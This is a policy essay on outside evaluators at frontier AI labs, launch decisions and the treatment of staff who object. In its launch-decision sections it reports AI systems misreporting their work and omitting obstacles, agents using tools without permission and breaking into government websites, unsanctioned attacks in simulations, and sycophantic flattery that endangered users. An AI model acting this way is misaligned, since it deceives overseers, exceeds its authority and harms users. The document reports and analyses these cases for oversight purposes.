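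METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its analysis. It can afford to refuse fees. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Most evaluators can't rely on raising that much. An article in Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic funding as unpredictable and too small for the growing demand, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund.

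If AI companies paid auditors through a common fund, an auditor's fee would no longer come directly from the company it audits. This probably matters, because pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them. AI auditors would still depend on the industry as a whole for their fees.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has set minimum conditions for embedded reviewers. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, reviewers should:

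- keep full editorial control of their reports
- disclose and manage conflicts of interest
- avoid significant commercial ties to the developer
- accept no payment or other reward that depends on the result

The forum also has a general standard for evaluators, AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, bases its published principles on AEF-1.

Reviewers can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they review. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

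The ties don't show that METR has gone easy on anyone, and its October review of Anthropic wasn't lenient. But Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and a harsh review doesn't disprove that.

### Who controls publication

The reviewers and the company can publish a detailed report with the evidence, a summary, a bare statement that a review took place, or nothing. The bare statement is the most likely to mislead, because readers may take the review as a sign of approval. Some agreements might include an exit clause, which lets the company block publication of the findings. Charnock and colleagues accept that such a clause could persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it could also keep the worst results from the public.

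They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The reviewers would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The company would publish a reply listing the recommendations it will adopt, the deadline for each, and its reasons for rejecting the rest.

Redaction terms determine how much of the reviewers' findings can be published. At OpenAI, the investigators were guaranteed only the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed narrower terms, under which the company could redact material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

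"Commercially sensitive" can still cover a great deal, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's November assessment showed. An agreement could let the board, or an outsider both sides accept, read the unredacted version.

### Where reviewers can take a serious finding

METR's public account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure in case the company had refused to fix what Rein found. Anthropic did act quickly, but reviewers shouldn't have to rely on goodwill. Charnock and colleagues compare three people or bodies to whom a reviewer could escalate a concern:

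- **A senior employee responsible for safety.** This is quick and fits existing arrangements. But that person may have approved the decision in question, or may lack the standing to stop it.
- **The board or another oversight body.** It can overrule management if it is independent and has the power to compel action.
- **A government body.** It may be able to investigate or order repairs, but companies will be less willing to volunteer for a review that could end there.

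They recommend using the first two now and adding the third for grave concerns that the company has failed to address. They don't specify what should trigger each step, so the agreement has to specify it. For the coding agent, the agreement might require the reviewers to go straight to the board if the agent destroys customers' data more often than stated in the written case. Individual reviewers should also keep any legal right to report serious danger to the authorities.

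Even under this full arrangement, reviewers can't stop a launch. They can only make sure that someone who can stop it knows what they found.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, shows how little an outside board can do without power. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018, and the following year it took the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of Taser-armed drones. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and within days Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine members, most of the board, resigned publicly, and Axon paused the project.

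The board had expertise, and a clear majority voted against the smaller trial, but the vote didn't oblige Axon to do anything. The mass resignation had more effect than the vote, but members who resign can't review the next project. A company that wants an advisory board to matter could at least promise to answer the board's objections in writing before announcing anything.

### What access costs the developer

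Developers worry most about trade secrets. Reviewers on the premises overhear conversations and see things outside their assignment. The developer can give reviewers company laptops, log what they open, screen what they take out and keep them away from unrelated teams. It can also make them wait before they join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be able to move straight to a rival, so a reviewer who has to wait could pose less risk than an employee.

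Having reviewers work on site can also be safer than sending material to them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but developers still have good reason to keep confidential material on their own premises.

Legal exposure is harder to remove. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, an American court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. An agreement can require reviewers to warn the developer of such a demand and to ask the court for confidentiality, but it can't override a court order. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers will have to bear much of this risk, since reviews are meant to find problems. As long as reviews are voluntary, companies can avoid the risk by not having them.

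Reviewers also face legal risks, which may lead them to test less or soften their conclusions. The developer can promise not to sue reviewers for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

Hosting reviewers also takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff. Much of the work is like taking on a new employee, and standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce it. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its model development and caused great cost and delay. Hosting one reviewer for three weeks is a small burden by comparison, although nobody can show that an earlier review would have prevented the attack.

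### Promises and what has followed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whatever its competitors do. The evaluators are to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing to anything.

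Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says that METR's team has begun to receive this access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, and that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

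At OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing the monitoring of internal agents. METR announced on 22 October that they had found new weaknesses. This was a real assessment and lasted longer than the first, but its length was fixed. METR's published updates up to early November mention no permanent team at OpenAI.

Anthropic's arrangement goes further than any before it, but it is voluntary. Amodei has called on governments to require the same of other companies. The White House accord that Anthropic signed in September also commits companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

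### Too few reviewers, and all of them guests

METR took part in all three completed exercises described here, two of them with Redwood Research. Few other organisations have people who can test a frontier model, understand a company's infrastructure and recognise when a test result is misleading. Permanent teams will make this shortage worse at first, because evaluators may have to take staff off research and pre-release testing.

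Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme and consortia in which several organisations combine their specialists. Large consulting firms could supply staff much faster, but they sell many other services, so whether they meet the forum's condition about commercial ties needs more checking than it would for a small nonprofit.

Evaluators' scarcity should give them some bargaining power, since companies that have promised outside scrutiny need someone to provide it. But the companies control access, and evaluators can't do this work without it. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR acknowledged being conscious that its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions.

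A developer that wants a blunt report can ease this pressure by guaranteeing reviewers access for a set period, whatever is in the first report, and by giving access to more than one organisation.

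## Turning objections into a launch decision

Whoever decides about a launch has to weigh any objection that reaches them against test results, users' reactions, a promised date and the downsides of waiting. OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it once weighed these things and made the wrong decision.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they probably made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

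Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

- Automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour generally looked good.
- A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions. They seemed to like it.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, but mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time.
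- Experienced staff had spent hours talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It launched, because users had responded well.

The update reached everyone between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports from the meantime. In one, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT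 said it was proud of them.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its experts. The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used those ratings as one sign that the update was ready, so a flattering model would score well in both training and testing.

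Still, "slightly off" is weak evidence. The testers hadn't named a harm, and they may have felt the same about other updates that turned out fine.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, add a trial phase for some updates, and publish known limitations with each update. In a brief three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Georgetown Law also asked who had authorised the release and what test result would have stopped it.

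### Google's chatbot and the altered recommendation

OpenAI's decision makers apparently knew about the testers' unease. At Google two years earlier, the dispute was over what happened to an objection on its way to the decision makers. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two reviewers had recommended against the imminent launch of Google's chatbot, Bard, because they thought it wasn't ready. According to two people familiar with the process, Jen Gennai, who led the reviewers' team, removed the recommendation from their risk assessment and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023.

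Gennai gave a different account. She told the newspaper that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

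Gennai may have been right about the assumptions and about the reviewers' role. But she could have put her corrections in a separate note and sent it to the senior leaders with the reviewers' original document. The leaders would then have known that two people who had examined the product thought it should not launch. Google could also have decided beforehand whether reviewers were allowed to make a recommendation.

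### The launch OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Researchers had raised concerns about the model during internal testing, Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than the previous version in two respects: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

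Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) and *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) attribute the decision to hold the model back to OpenAI, without naming who made it. Beaumont calls it a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says that OpenAI would not release the model. These descriptions differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same underlying model.

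These researchers had a stronger case than the GPT-4o testers because they had results from alignment tests, a previous version to compare them with, and two specific kinds of bad behaviour to point to. OpenAI's rules may have changed too. In April 2025 its tests for deception rarely blocked a launch, but in September 2026 deception was one of the two reasons for stopping one. That is what OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update.

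But OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Nobody can tell from this case whether the same objection would have succeeded without that pressure.

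OpenAI had strong reasons not to stop. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and Jackson describes users promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision, but finds it worrying that the decision was up to a company with such strong reasons to launch.

The previous version was also a weak standard for comparison. On the day OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. A company that compares each model only with the last one could keep releasing equally unsafe models.

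OpenAI went ahead with another model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers that model and includes tests for deceiving users and for respecting warnings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles the dishonesty that helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. The new fault may be much milder, but to judge that, a reader would need scores for GPT-6.1 Astra and the new models on the same tests, and a pass mark OpenAI had set beforehand.

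### How much an objection should count

When the experts object and the users are happy, as in April 2025, how worried the decision maker should be depends on how often the experts object to launches that would have been fine. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose that 20 of a company's 1,000 launches (2%) would do serious harm, and that its experts object to 60% of the harmful launches and 10% of the harmless ones. They would object to 12 harmful launches and 98 harmless ones, or 110 in all. A launch that draws an objection therefore has about an 11% chance of doing serious harm, compared with 2% for launches overall.

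The company then tries the product on a small group of users. They like 80% of the harmful launches and 90% of the harmless ones. Of the 110 launches that experts objected to, about 98 get a good result from users, and about 10 of those 98 are harmful. So the chance of harm is still about 10%:

*p* = (0.02 × 0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.098

The good result hardly lowers the chance that the launch is harmful, because users also like most harmful launches. A bad result would have changed that chance more, raising it to about 20%.

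Let *C* be the cost of a delay and *L* the loss it would prevent if the launch is harmful. A delay saves *pL* on average, so the company should delay when *pL* is greater than *C*. With *p* at about 10%, this means *L* must be more than about ten times *C*. For the coding agent from earlier sections, if two more weeks would cost $2 million, a delay is worthwhile when a harmful launch would do more than about $20 million of damage.

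The result changes a great deal with the rate of false alarms:

| Share of harmless launches that experts object to | Objections per 1,000 launches | Chance of harm after an objection and a good user test | Delay if *L* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 32 | 35% | 3 × *C* |
| 10% | 110 | 10% | 10 × *C* |
| 30% | 306 | 3.5% | 29 × *C* |
| 60% | 600 | 1.8% | 56 × *C* |

In the last row, the experts object to harmful and harmless launches equally often, so their objections don't help predict which launches will be harmful. Most companies probably don't know which row describes them.

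Even with a false-alarm rate of 10%, about nine in ten of these objections concern launches that would have gone well. An executive who overrules a few of them will usually see nothing bad happen and may decide that the objectors worry too much, which would be wrong if *L* is large enough. It would also be unfair to hold a single false alarm against an objector, though companies have dismissed people who objected.

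The formula leaves out several things:

- A delay prevents the loss only if someone uses the time to find and fix the fault. If they would succeed half the time, the harm has to be about twenty times the cost of the delay, instead of ten.
- The company pays for the delay, while users and strangers may suffer most of the harm. *L* has to include their losses too.
- The calculation assumes that the experts and the users make mistakes independently. With a sycophantic model, users might like harmful versions more than harmless ones. If they liked 95% of the harmful launches and 90% of the harmless ones, a good user test would slightly raise the chance of harm.
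- A company can withdraw a chatbot update in a day, as OpenAI did, although that doesn't undo the harm already done. It can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so the possible loss is larger.

An executive can also order another test before choosing between launching and a long delay. The objection may help identify a better test. Suppose a two-day test would detect 90% of harmful launches and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If the coding agent passed, the chance of harm would fall from about 10% to about 1%. If it failed, the chance would rise to about two-thirds. For most values of *L*, the result would be enough to decide whether to launch. In April 2025, a quick comparison of how often the old and new versions of GPT-4o agreed with bad ideas might have been enough to make that decision.

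For the worst harms the formula isn't much use, because nobody can estimate the probability of the harm or the size of the loss with any confidence. A company does better to decide well before the launch what evidence of safety it will require, and to delay the launch until it has that evidence.

### Four decision rules

A company also needs a rule for what happens when the objector and the decision maker still disagree. The main choices are:

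| Rule | What happens after an objection | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The executive considers it and decides | The executive can ignore it without giving a reason |
| Written reply required | The executive can't launch until they have answered it in writing | The reply may be a formality |
| Veto that only the board can lift | The launch stops unless the board votes to proceed | Reviewers may be afraid to use it, or the board may simply trust management |
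| Automatic delay | The launch waits for a fixed time or until the product passes a test | Frequent false alarms make it expensive, so managers look for ways round it |

OpenAI seems to have treated the GPT-4o testers' unease as advice. Treating objections this way is quick, and it may suit a small change that the company can easily reverse. But OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle, and it concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. That is a good reason not to rely on advice alone for any change that reaches hundreds of millions of people.

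A written reply takes little effort and leaves the executive free to launch. It is useful only if it gives a specific reason: that the evidence is mistaken, that the harm would be small, that a safeguard deals with it, or that delay would do more harm than good. Everyone then knows who accepted the risk and why, as they did with NASA's 2006 *Discovery* launch.

A veto held by reviewers would stop a launch unless directors stepped in, whereas under the OpenAI framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, a launch went ahead by default. Part-time directors may find it hard to judge a technical dispute in a few days, so they should hear from the reviewers as well as from management before they vote.

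OpenAI came close to an automatic delay in August 2026, before it released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

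That delay ended in a compromise. OpenAI announced that it would at first limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records the release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning, at the critical level and with stronger protections. A restricted release like this often has fewer drawbacks than a full delay and can still prevent much of the harm.

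Competition makes it harder to stick to any delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI pausing some work on its models days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In the formula, a rival that keeps going raises *C* but doesn't reduce *L*, even if executives are tempted to think that the harm will happen anyway.

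A company can have fewer automatic delays by requiring two objections instead of one. In the invented example, if two experts judged each launch separately, they would both object to about 7 of the 20 harmful launches and 10 of the 980 harmless ones. The company would delay 17 launches instead of 110, and about four in ten delays would be justified instead of one in nine. But it would miss 5 of the 12 harmful launches that a single expert would have caught. These figures hold only if the experts haven't discussed the launch beforehand.

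Different objections need different rules. A reasonable arrangement would require a written reply to any staff member's objection, and an automatic delay of a few days when someone names a serious harm that the company could test for in that time. The delay needs a fixed end, or one determined opponent could block a product indefinitely. The company could reserve the veto for appointed reviewers who think a launch might kill people or cause irreversible damage.

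### A record of each objection

Whatever the rule, the company should keep a dissent record, a short document with six entries. An invented one for the coding agent might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Customers approve deletions without reading what the agent wants to delete. |
| Evidence | In a trial, 14 of 20 customers clicked "approve" within two seconds. |
| Predicted harm | In the first three months, at least ten business customers will permanently lose files they need. Chance: 30%. |
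| Reply | We will keep deleted files for 30 days so that customers can restore them. This lowers the chance to about 5%, so we will launch on time. |
| Decider | The head of product, by name, with the date |
| Date for checking | Three months after launch, when internal audit will count the customers who lost files |

The objector writes the claim, the evidence and the predicted harm. A manager who disagrees can add a comment but can't edit those entries. This rule would have prevented the dispute over the Bard assessment. The decider writes and signs the reply. Everyone should finish writing before the launch, because people remember their doubts differently once they know what happened.

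Few objections arrive as testable claims. A tester who says that a model feels slightly off should get help turning that feeling into a claim, such as "this version supports bad decisions more often than the current one". Someone can then test the claim by asking both versions to comment on a hundred bad decisions. If the tester can't state a specific claim, the company should still record the unease and ask other testers whether they share it.

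Checking one prediction proves little. If an objector puts the chance of harm at 30% and is right, the harm will still not occur 70% of the time. Over many launches, the company can use its records to work out how often each group of experts raises false alarms, which it needs for the formula. It will learn much more slowly how many harmful launches its experts catch. If 2% of launches are harmful, a company has to make about 50, on average, to see one.

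Two complications can distort the figures. If the company changes the product in response to an objection, as in the example, the original prediction no longer applies and the record needs a new one. If it cancels a launch, nobody finds out what would have happened, but the company can still test the model in the laboratory for the predicted harm. Without such tests, it will check only the objections it overruled, which are probably the weaker ones.

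Without such records, a company may be unable to answer the questions Georgetown Law asked about GPT-4o: who approved the update, which internal reports described the problem, and what the company did about those reports. Company lawyers may dislike keeping the records, since a court could demand them after an accident. The board should be able to read every record. If management overrules an objection that predicted serious harm, it should send that objection to the board, before the launch if there is time.

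## Why employees who object are sidelined

A dissent record reaches the board only if an employee is willing to write the objection down. Many employees are unwilling, and some who do write one down later lose influence or leave. Organisational researchers have several explanations for this, most of which don't require a manager to set out to punish anyone. Disputes at Google and OpenAI fit some of these explanations, but outsiders know too little about any of the disputes to be sure that the explanations apply.

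### Who pays for an objection and who gains

Suppose an engineer thinks the coding agent from earlier sections will destroy customers' files. If the engineer objects and is right, the customers and all the shareholders benefit, but only the engineer suffers if the objection annoys the wrong executive.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how lopsided this can be. The objection has a 10% chance of being right, as in the earlier example, and a 30% chance of changing the decision. A harmful launch would cost the company $20 million, so the objection saves it $600,000 on average. An engineer who owns 0.01% of the shares gains $60 of that. If objecting brings even a 2% chance of losing $1 million in shares the engineer would have received by staying, the engineer loses $20,000 on average, more than 300 times the gain.

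This calculation leaves out conscience and pride in one's work, which do lead people to object. But a company that relies on those motives will hear mostly from people who are unusually brave or already planning to leave.

More witnesses don't necessarily make it more likely that someone will speak up. In the "volunteer's dilemma", which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, everyone benefits if at least one person speaks up, but whoever speaks suffers a loss. Let *b* be the benefit to each person and *c* the smaller loss from speaking. If *n* people decide separately and all follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody speaks is (*c*/*b*) to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). When the loss is half the benefit, that chance is 25% with two witnesses and 46% with ten.

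Colleagues can talk to each other and object together, so no one has to bear the consequences alone. In July 2026, staff at several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, reports that the signers included 394 OpenAI employees.

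### Challenge and loyalty

Ethan Burris's *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012) compared employees' comments to managers that challenge the way things are done with comments that support it. In one field study and two experiments, managers rated employees who spoke in more challenging ways as worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas. Managers also saw these employees as less loyal and more threatening, which partly explained the lower ratings. The challengers in the field study might really have been worse at their jobs, but the experiments make it less likely that this explains the whole effect.

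An objection to a launch is hard to phrase as support for the launch. Presenting the objection as a way to protect the company's customers may help, but a company that listens only to tactful engineers will miss some faults.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of leaving OpenAI in 2024 closely matches what Burris found. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. He sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was poorly protected against foreign spies. *OpenAI #8*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, relays Aschenbrenner's claims that the personnel department gave him an official warning for sending the memo, and that OpenAI later questioned him about the team's loyalty to the company.

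Silicon UK reported that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that his concerns did not lead to his departure. If his account of the warning is right, OpenAI treated a message to its own directors as an offence, even though directors are the people a worried employee most needs to reach.

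### Silence that looks like agreement

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken describe a "climate of silence", in which staff share a belief that speaking up about problems is pointless or dangerous. They attribute it partly to managers who fear criticism and assume that management knows best. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements. Three years later, they and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss, most commonly because they feared how others would see them. The sample is small, but the experience seems to be common.

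A climate of silence can develop without threats. If a manager ignores an objection and gives no reason, colleagues who notice may keep quiet about the next launch. The manager then takes their silence for agreement, and later launches get even less scrutiny.

OpenAI may have set aside warnings from its own staff before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty US House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

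This is a third-hand account, and the executives may have given fuller reasons. But anyone at OpenAI who knew about the exchange had reason to doubt that another warning would help. In September, OpenAI gave its staff better reason to speak up when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns about the model.

### Shares and release dates

Staff at frontier developers often receive part of their pay in shares, so a successful launch can make everyone involved in the decision richer, while nobody gets a bonus for preventing an accident. Competition adds to the pressure. If a rival launches first, a company can see within days what it lost by delaying, but it may never see the harm that the delay prevented.

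This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI staff with more shares object less. Shares also give staff a reason to protect the company from a disaster, though a weak one, as the $60 in the example shows.

Money can also damage the credibility of people who leave. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, collected reactions to one resignation from OpenAI. Some commenters wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This would help readers judge their motives. But objectors can look bought if they stay, or as if they waited for the money if they leave rich, and these suspicions are irrelevant to whether their objections are correct.

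### Evidence that objectors can't show

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that they offered few details. Employees bound by such agreements may breach them by giving details, but their objections are easy to dismiss as vague if they don't.

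Companies can also control what their researchers publish. According to Fortune (2024), Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Such limits don't depend on personal hostility, since Brundage left on friendly enough terms that Altman commented on a draft of his farewell post.

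AI companies have secrets worth protecting. In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. A description of a new model's design could help a competitor or a foreign government. But it may also be the only way to show that the design is dangerous, and the company decides who may see the description. Similarly, Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about accidents.

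### Removing a team without dismissing anyone

A company can remove a source of objections by reorganising. OpenAI's superalignment team lost both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI then disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work across the company. Leike publicly criticised OpenAI for investing too little in that work.

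Moving one person can have a similar effect. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* discusses the reassignment of Aleksander Mądry, who had led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks. An unnamed former employee said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role there "who was empowered at all". Because Mądry kept a job at OpenAI, a count of dismissals would not include his case.

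One good reason to reorganise is that safety staff who join a product team can object while the design is still open. But the change weakens review if they lose the authority they had as a separate team. If that team could delay a launch and its former members can now only advise their product managers, the company has weakened its review even if it has kept every researcher.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

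In December 2020 Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who jointly led its team on the ethics of AI. Gebru had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. These included energy use, prejudice absorbed from training data, and fluent text that leads readers to think the model understands what it writes. Google had told the group to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

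Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline and had ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models. Gebru set conditions for staying and asked who had reviewed the paper. Google rejected the conditions and said it accepted her resignation. It also criticised an email in which she had urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.

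Gebru replied that she hadn't resigned. She said she had proposed to discuss a leaving date, and Google had dismissed her while she was on holiday. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had led some people to doubt their place at Google, but didn't say that Google had dismissed Gebru.

Futility explains at least the email, since Gebru had said openly that speaking up was useless. Google's reaction also fits Burris's results, because the company described the email as inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Secrecy had less effect than usual, because *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* was published in March 2021 and anyone can judge the objection for themselves. But even a reader who thinks the paper was right can't tell whether Google would have kept an author who followed its review procedure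 and set no conditions.

### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults who had verified their age, a feature known as adult mode. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed it. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that OpenAI's advisory council on well-being and AI also asked the company to reconsider the release (summarised in TechSpot, 2026).

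OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Journal's sources said a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. She called the accusation "absolutely false". KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* attributes the accusation to OpenAI itself. In the company statement that TechSpot describes, OpenAI only praised her contributions and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her views on adult mode or any other issue she had raised.

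In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. By then OpenAI had already dismissed Beiermeister, who had opposed it. The decision to put the product on hold doesn't show why she was dismissed. A company can dismiss someone for genuine misconduct and later find that the same person was right about a product. It can also use a complaint as a pretext, or investigate it more eagerly because the accused is unpopular with executives. Someone would need to read the complaint and compare the investigation with others at OpenAI to tell which of these happened.

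### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, traces the investigation to a September article about Astra, then a new OpenAI model. The article described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that the researchers had set messages to disappear in conversations with Ryan Greenblatt,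 an outside safety researcher then at Redwood Research.

OpenAI said publicly that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. It didn't link the dismissals to the researchers' contact with METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

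The researchers dispute this in detail:

- All three deny being the source of the article. Korbak and colleagues argue that it damaged their own efforts to get AI companies to agree limits on such designs.
- Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation as it went along.
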